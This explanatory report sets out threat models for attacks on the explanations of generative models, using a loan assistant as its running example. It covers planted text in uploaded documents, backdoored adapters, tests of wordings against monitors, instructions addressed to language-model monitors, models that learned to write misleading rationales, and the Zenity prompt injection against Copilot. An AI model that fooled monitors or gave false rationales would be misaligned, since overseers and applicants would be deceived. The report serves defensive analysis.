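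A verifier can also check the quality of an explanation, and not just whether the explainer ran correctly. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) presents a method for doing this with claims about which training examples influenced a model. An untrusted party with a lot of computing power produces the attributions, and the verifier checks them by retraining the model. The number of retrainings grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, and does not depend on the size of the dataset. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many retrainings, and few verifiers could afford even one for a large language model.

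### Attacks with no tested defence on large generative models

The table lists the main attacks on attribution scores with the closest defence and the models on which researchers tested it.

| Attack | Closest defence | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the input to move the heat map and keep the output | Adversarial training | A small image classifier |
| Edit the input to change the output and hide the edited words | EnsembleSHAP's certificate | BERT and image classifiers |
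| Explain a different model from the one that decides | ExpProof | Networks with under 1,000 weights, and small random forests |
| Train the model to mislead the explainer | An explainer the developer did not expect | Small classifiers |

None of these tests involved a large model writing free text. The nearest results on generative models come from Wang and Jia's uncertified tests and from checks on retrieved passages, such as the defence against citation laundering. These checks look for the source of an answer and do not protect a heat map over its words.

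Training a model so that the explainer produces misleading scores is the hardest of these attacks to defend against, because the developer controls the training that would make the model smoother and can obtain valid proofs even for a model trained this way.

Adversarial training would be the easiest of these defences to try on a larger scale. Researchers could run TextExplanationFooler on an open-weight chatbot before and after adversarial fine-tuning, and also measure how much the heat maps vary when the prompt stays the same. The result would show whether Hahnemann and colleagues' findings on photographs or Sinha and colleagues' findings on text apply better to generative models.

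## What a threat model for explaining generative models should include

A defence for explanations works against only some adversaries. A proof that LIME ran correctly stops a lender from explaining the wrong model, but it does not protect against a false statement in a retrieved web page. Anyone choosing a defence first needs a threat model that states what the system has to protect, from whom, and what the adversary knows and can change. For explanations, the threat model also has to state who reads them and what those readers use them to decide.

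Suppose the lender's chatbot now advises a clerk on loan applications. It reads the application form, retrieves passages from the lending policy and the applicant's uploaded documents, and calls a tool that fetches a credit record. It then recommends approval or refusal, cites passages and writes a rationale. A separate program computes a heat map for auditors, and another monitors the model's reasoning and alerts a supervisor if something looks wrong.

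### A framework built for classifiers

Noppel and Wressnegger describe adversaries by their capabilities, knowledge, constraints and goals. Their 2024 version has three capabilities: changing the input, the model or the whole system. Noppel's dissertation adds a fourth, changing the training data. Control of the system isn't always the strongest capability, because an operator who can overwrite any output may still be unable to change the data that another company trains on.

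Constraints limit what the adversary can do unnoticed. Someone who edits inputs may have to keep the changes small, make the same change to every input, or stay within one region. Someone who replaces a model has to get the replacement past the buyer's tests, which might compare its accuracy with the original's or check how often the two models agree. The choice of test matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time can still disagree on 20% of inputs if they make their mistakes on different inputs.

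Some attacks on predictions stay dormant until someone compresses the model or stores its weights at lower precision. Noppel considers similar attacks on explanations easy to imagine. The lender should therefore test the version it runs, not just the file it received.

An adversary's goal is to preserve, alter or ignore the output, and likewise the explanation. Noppel distinguishes three ways to alter an explanation:

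- A targeted attack always produces the same explanation, such as "income too low".
- An untargeted attack produces anything far from the original.
- A semitargeted attack makes a change that depends on the input, such as removing one reason from a rationale and leaving the rest intact.

A semitargeted attack seems the most useful against the loan assistant, because a clerk would soon notice the same rationale on every file. Preserving an explanation also takes care. Noppel warns that copying what a human expert would highlight can reveal an attack, because honestly trained models often highlight something else.

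The framework also defines what it means for explanations to be robust. Many papers use some version of this condition:

$$d(x,x') \le \delta \ \text{ and } \ f(x') = f(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad D\big(g(f,x),\, g(f,x')\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

If two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are within distance $\delta$ of each other and get the same output, their explanations may differ by at most $\varepsilon$. A stricter condition replaces $\varepsilon$ with $K\,d(x,x')$, where $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the inputs, so the limit is lower for smaller edits. With $K = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the stricter condition limits the difference to 0.2, so any explanation that meets it also meets the first condition with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The reverse isn't true, because an explanation that changes by 0.2 after a tiny edit meets the first condition but fails the stricter one.

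The threat model must still require matching outputs, because a changed decision needs a different explanation. But checking individual inputs has limited value. Noppel and Wressnegger show that the condition can hold around each of two inputs, with a different $\delta$ for each, even though no useful $\delta$ works for all inputs. These conditions also don't require the explanation to be true.

### What generated text adds

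The framework assumes that each input has one label and one explanation. The loan assistant samples its text, so its operator can generate several rationales and show the most convenient one. If one rationale in 20 leaves out the postcode, an operator who generates 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one that does. The chosen rationale is genuine output, and the operator has changed neither the model nor the prompt. A threat model should therefore specify who can request new samples and who keeps the discarded ones.

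An adversary can falsify one sentence of a long answer and leave the rest unchanged. If an answer to a customer makes 20 claims, each with a citation, and an attack falsifies only the citation for a fee, 95% of the citations may still be correct. The average would look good despite the one error that costs the customer money. The threat model should therefore list the most important claims, and evaluators should measure them separately.

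An adversary has more possible goals when a system shows several explanations together. If the system shows an output, a rationale, a citation and a heat map, the adversary can preserve or alter each one, which gives 15 combinations that alter at least one. Readers may also take agreement between the explanations as confirmation. This is risky for the rationale and the citation, because the same model writes both and a single planted passage can influence both.

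If nobody reads an uploaded or retrieved document in full, perhaps because it is 40 pages long, its author can add whole paragraphs to influence the model. In the framework's terms, this adversary controls a region of the input but doesn't have to make the changes imperceptible. A model with tools can also act before it answers. If planted text leads it to fetch the wrong person's credit record, a rationale for the final recommendation may omit the lookup. The software should log tool calls itself and not rely on the model's account of them.

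When a monitoring program reads the explanation, the threat model has to treat the monitor as another model under attack. A monitor doesn't apply more scrutiny after repeated odd cases, as a human reader might, and an adversary with a copy of it can test thousands of wordings against it. If the monitor is a language model, the reasoning it reads can also contain instructions addressed to it.

### What to protect

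Faithfulness is hard to protect as an abstract property, so it helps to turn it into testable claims. For example, if income is the deciding factor in the rationale for a recommendation, a higher income should change the recommendation in a good share of runs. Changing a factor that isn't in the rationale, such as the postcode, should make little difference.

Secrecy covers the model, its training data and the people described in the prompt. It can conflict with faithfulness, because the full reasoning that an auditor needs also helps a competitor copy the model. The lender can reduce the conflict by giving each reader a different version of the explanation. An applicant needs the main reasons and the relevant policy passages, while an auditor may need the original reasoning under a confidentiality agreement. The threat model should specify which version each reader gets, since a single version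 will reveal too much to some readers and too little to others.

Availability means the reader gets a usable explanation in time. An applicant with 14 days to appeal gains little from an explanation that arrives after 20 days. An attacker could prevent a usable explanation without falsifying anything, for example by planting a puzzle that makes the model reason until it reaches its length limit. A lender could do the same by sending 30 pages of accurate but irrelevant detail.

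### Who the adversary is

The table lists people and systems that could falsify the loan assistant's explanations.

| Adversary | What it can change | What it is likely to know | Possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The form and the conversation | The explanations shown to customers | An approval that looks justified |
| Author of a retrieved document | One or more passages | What people are likely to ask | A false claim with a respectable citation |
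| Supplier of weights or data | The model, before delivery | The model, and perhaps the buyer's tests | A sale, or a hidden backdoor |
| Provider that runs the model | Everything behind the interface | Every query | A successful audit |
| Operator of the display | Which explanations appear, and how | The finished outputs | Fewer complaints and appeals |
| The model itself | The text it generates | Whatever is in its prompt | None needed |

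The last row covers cases in which nobody planned an attack, but training that rewarded convincing rationales taught the model to write misleading ones. A log kept by other software is a useful check on the model because the model can't alter it.

Adversaries can also work together. Noppel demonstrates a composite attack on image classifiers in which poisoned training data plants an ordinary backdoor, and small changes to each image later keep the trigger from showing up in the heat map. Different people could carry out the two parts, so a threat model that covers only individual adversaries would leave out the combination.

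It is safest to assume that the adversary knows which explainer and defences the lender uses, since documentation and former employees often reveal them. The adversary can also learn from the explanations. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022) points out that security research sometimes gives explanations to users in a way that also exposes those explanations to adversaries. In lending, the user and the adversary may be the same person. An applicant who learns that their income was too low can look for a better-paid job or forge a payslip.

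### Who reads the explanation

A threat model should include the reader's expertise and purpose, because the same false explanation can be harmless to one reader and harmful to another. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) sorts attacks by these two factors. Its framework is supported by arguments and not experiments, but it is useful for describing the reader in a threat model.

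If nobody has time to read an explanation before the decision takes effect, as in a self-driving car, an attacker only needs to change the output. Readers who know nothing about the task may accept almost any explanation. An expert will notice an explanation that is plainly wrong, so the attacker has to rely on ambiguity, for instance by stressing a genuine but minor feature of the case.

Sometimes the explanation matters more than the output. Vadillo and colleagues describe a model that rightly rejects a loan request but gives the wrong reason, so the applicant can't fix the real problem. They also describe attacks that make a rejection appear to depend on race or religion, which would make people distrust the model. A lender's competitor might want to do this, so the threat model should include adversaries who try to discredit a sound model as well as those who try to hide a model's flaws.

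An attacker can also exploit a mistake an expert has already made, which is easier than changing the expert's mind. Vadillo and colleagues describe forcing a diagnostic model to agree with a doctor who is already wrong. Suppose a clinical assistant would have contradicted the doctor's diagnosis, but an attacker alters the notes so that it agrees and cites a guideline. The doctor is then less likely to order another test.

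Researchers rarely check what readers do with explanations. Nadeem and colleagues selected 75 studies from more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in computer security. Of the 75, 58% aimed to assist users, but researchers conducted user studies in only 14% of cases.

For the loan assistant, the threat model could record these readers and decisions:

| Reader | Explanation | Decision at risk |
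|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Rationale and citations | Whether to follow the recommendation |
| Applicant | Summary of the reasons | Whether to appeal, and what to change |
| Auditor | Heat map and original reasoning | Whether to investigate the lender |
| Monitoring program | Reasoning and tool log | Whether to alert a supervisor |

### Measuring whether an attack succeeded

Rauba and colleagues' comparison of sampled answers can be adapted to test whether an attack changes a rationale by more than ordinary sampling does. Experimenters would sample many explanations for the original prompt and many for the attacked one. Let $B$ be the average distance between an explanation from one group and an explanation from the other. Let $W_0$ and $W_1$ be the average distances between two explanations within the original group and within the attacked group. The change due to the attack is then

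$$\text{excess} = B - \tfrac{1}{2}(W_0 + W_1).$$

Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant mainly because of their postcode. Without an attack, its rationales give the postcode as the main reason 70% of the time and income 30% of the time. After the attack, they give the postcode 10% of the time and income 90% of the time. The distance between two rationales is 0 if they give the same main reason and 1 if they don't.

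- Two original rationales differ with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$.
- Two attacked rationales differ with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$.
- An original and an attacked rationale differ with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$.

The excess is $0.66 - 0.30 = 0.36$. A rationale from before the attack and one from after it would contain different reasons 66% of the time, but two rationales would differ 42% of the time even without an attack.

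With few samples, some excess can appear by chance. To allow for this, experimenters can pool the two groups, split them at random many times and calculate the excess for each split. The real excess should be larger than at least 95% of these values. They should also repeat the measurement with a harmless edit, such as swapping a word for a synonym. If the harmless edit produces an excess of 0.06, only about 0.30 of the attack's effect is due to the attacker's skill.

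A prediction-preserving attack has to keep the output's meaning. In the loan case, that means the same decision, amount and conditions, whatever the wording. A model that refuses an applicant in 80% of runs gives the same decision in only 68% of pairs of runs, so experimenters can't expect every pair to match. They should compare refusal rates instead, and compare rationales only among the refusals. This takes many runs, because the difference between two refusal rates of about 80% has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points with 100 runs of each prompt, and 1.8 with 1,000.

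An explanation-preserving attack, by contrast, must change the decision while keeping the excess near zero. For both kinds of attack, experimenters must also show that the explanation is false, for example by changing the postcode and rerunning the model.

Finally, the attack has to affect what a reader does. If 30% of refused applicants appeal after an accurate explanation and 12% appeal after a forged one, the attack prevents 18 appeals per 100 refusals. Both groups must receive the same refusal, or the comparison will mix the effects of the explanation and the decision. For the monitoring program, the equivalent measure is how much the attack reduces the share of bad cases caught at the same false-alarm rate.

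A distance between explanations can't replace this last step. In Noppel's experiments, seven people judged whether manipulated heat maps were close enough to the attacker's target to count as forged. Based on their judgements, the distance limit was 0.084 when the target was a square and 0.141 when it was the right half of the image. A map at a distance of 0.10 would therefore count as forged for the right-half target but not for the square. The participants also judged only whether the maps looked like the target, and made no decisions based on them.

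### Three adversaries and three controls

The table gives the full threat model for three adversaries. The applicant plants the line about a senior officer's approval, this time in an employer's letter. A supplier sells the lender an adapter with a backdoor that approves any application containing a certain phrase in the "purpose of loan" field. The lender wants to refuse people from certain postcodes without an auditor noticing.

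| Field | Applicant | Adapter supplier | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | Faithfulness of the rationale | Faithfulness of the rationale and heat map | Faithfulness of everything the auditor sees |
| What the adversary knows | Explanations from earlier applications | The adapted model and the usual acceptance tests | The whole system and every query |
| What it can change | One uploaded document | The adapter, before delivery | The model, the explainer and the display |
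| What limits it | Few attempts, no view of the reasoning | The adapter must pass the lender's tests | Decisions must look lawful |
| Goal | Change the decision, keep the explanation | Change the decision when the phrase appears, keep the explanation | Keep the decision, change the explanation |
| Reader and decision | The clerk approves the loan | The clerk approves the loan | The auditor closes the case |
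| Sign of success | The line raises approvals, but rationales don't mention it | The phrase raises approvals, but the explanations look normal | The postcode changes decisions, but the explanations blame income |
| Control | Pass on only the salary and dates from uploads | Have an unrelated model assess the same application | Let the auditor submit paired applications |

The applicant's attack depends on free text reaching the model that makes the recommendation. If a simple program passes only the salary and dates from the letter to that model, the planted line never reaches it. This doesn't stop the supplier, whose phrase is in a form field that the model needs to read.

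A second model from another supplier is unlikely to contain the same backdoor, so it should reject some of the applications that the phrase gets approved. The lender can have a person review the cases where the models disagree. If they disagree on 10% of ordinary applications, a lender with 1,000 applications a day would have to review about 100, which may be acceptable for large loans. The second model doesn't reliably stop the applicant, because the line about the senior officer might lead both models to approve the application.

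The lender could switch off either control or ignore its results, so someone else has to check the lender. An auditor can do this without trusting any explanation, by submitting applications that are identical except for the postcode and comparing the decisions. With 200 applications from each postcode and refusal rates of 80% and 60%, the difference would be about 4.5 times its standard error. The applications have to arrive through the ordinary channel and look real, or the lender could recognise them as a test and treat them fairly.

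### What guidance and the law require

Current security guidance covers parts of this threat model but rarely names explanations as something to protect. The 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, a US government taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, sorts attacks on generative models by whether they disrupt availability, violate integrity, compromise privacy or enable misuse. A forged explanation would fit under integrity but has no category of its own. OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models has no such category either, though its entries on prompt injection, poisoning and misinformation cover several ways to falsify an explanation.

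MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, comes closer. It includes manipulating the parts of an answer that make the answer look trustworthy, and gives citations as an example. A security team that follows ATLAS would consider false citations, but might not think of heat maps or written reasoning.

European law addresses the right to an explanation more directly than the security of explanations. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The deployer, which is the organisation using the system (here, the lender), must provide them. The right covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it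 harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The quoted words do not refer to heat maps, rationales or protection from tampering. An explanation that gave the wrong main reason would presumably fail the requirement, but a refused applicant would be unlikely to discover the error.

Article 86's starting date is not entirely clear. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 as an exception. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives creditworthiness assessment as an example of a use with that later date.

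The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in service before the later date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. These provisions suggest that an applicant can't rely on Article 86 against the lender before December 2027, and perhaps not even then if the lender keeps an old system unchanged. An applicant could still argue that Article 86 already applies because the system only needs to be listed in Annex III.

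A clinical assistant may fall outside Article 86, which refers only to Annex III. If the assistant counts as high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, it comes under Annex I, whose rules start on 2 August 2028.

The amendments also let the EU's AI Office order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explanations relating to them. A company that replies with misleading information can be fined. The power mainly covers systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and some systems provided by financial institutions are exempt, so it might not cover the loan assistant. Where the power applies, a company that gave the regulator a forged explanation would risk a fine even if its model's decisions were lawful.

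### Are these attacks practical?

Some of Noppel's results support the objection that hardly anyone would bother with such attacks. The small image changes that hide a backdoor's trigger from the heat map required access to the trained model, and they didn't work on other models. Forging an explanation also took more optimisation. Noppel's attacks on the label alone used 7 steps, while attacks on the label and the explanation together needed at least 200 before the forgery stopped improving. Noppel writes that the importance of these attacks in real settings is still an open question.

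However, these experiments used small image classifiers. Many attacks on a loan assistant would require no optimisation, so the difficulty of computing an invisible change to a photograph is irrelevant to them. For example, an applicant can type a sentence into a letter, and a lender can pick the most flattering of 20 rationales.

MITRE ATLAS records an August 2024 exercise in which researchers at the security company Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that searches a company's documents and messages. They sent a user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asked for bank details for a payment, Copilot returned the attackers' details, and the hidden instructions manipulated the document reference in the reply to make it look trustworthy. The test shows that an outsider could falsify both an answer and its apparent source in a deployed system.

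Few incidents are known, but this is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. A prediction-preserving attack doesn't change the answer, so nobody has a wrong answer to report. Even if someone discovers that a rationale was false, an attack looks like the ordinary unfaithfulness of language models unless there is a record of who changed what. Companies could more easily tell the two apart if they logged retrieved passages, discarded samples and changes to the display.

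Noppel suggests judging the danger of an attack by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. For the loan assistant, planted text deserves attention first, because any applicant can try it. Misreporting by the lender comes next, because the lender has a motive and faces few technical obstacles. A backdoored adapter is probably less common, but one could affect every application that contains the trigger phrase. Optimised word changes that alter a heat map come last, at least until someone demonstrates them on a large generative model.
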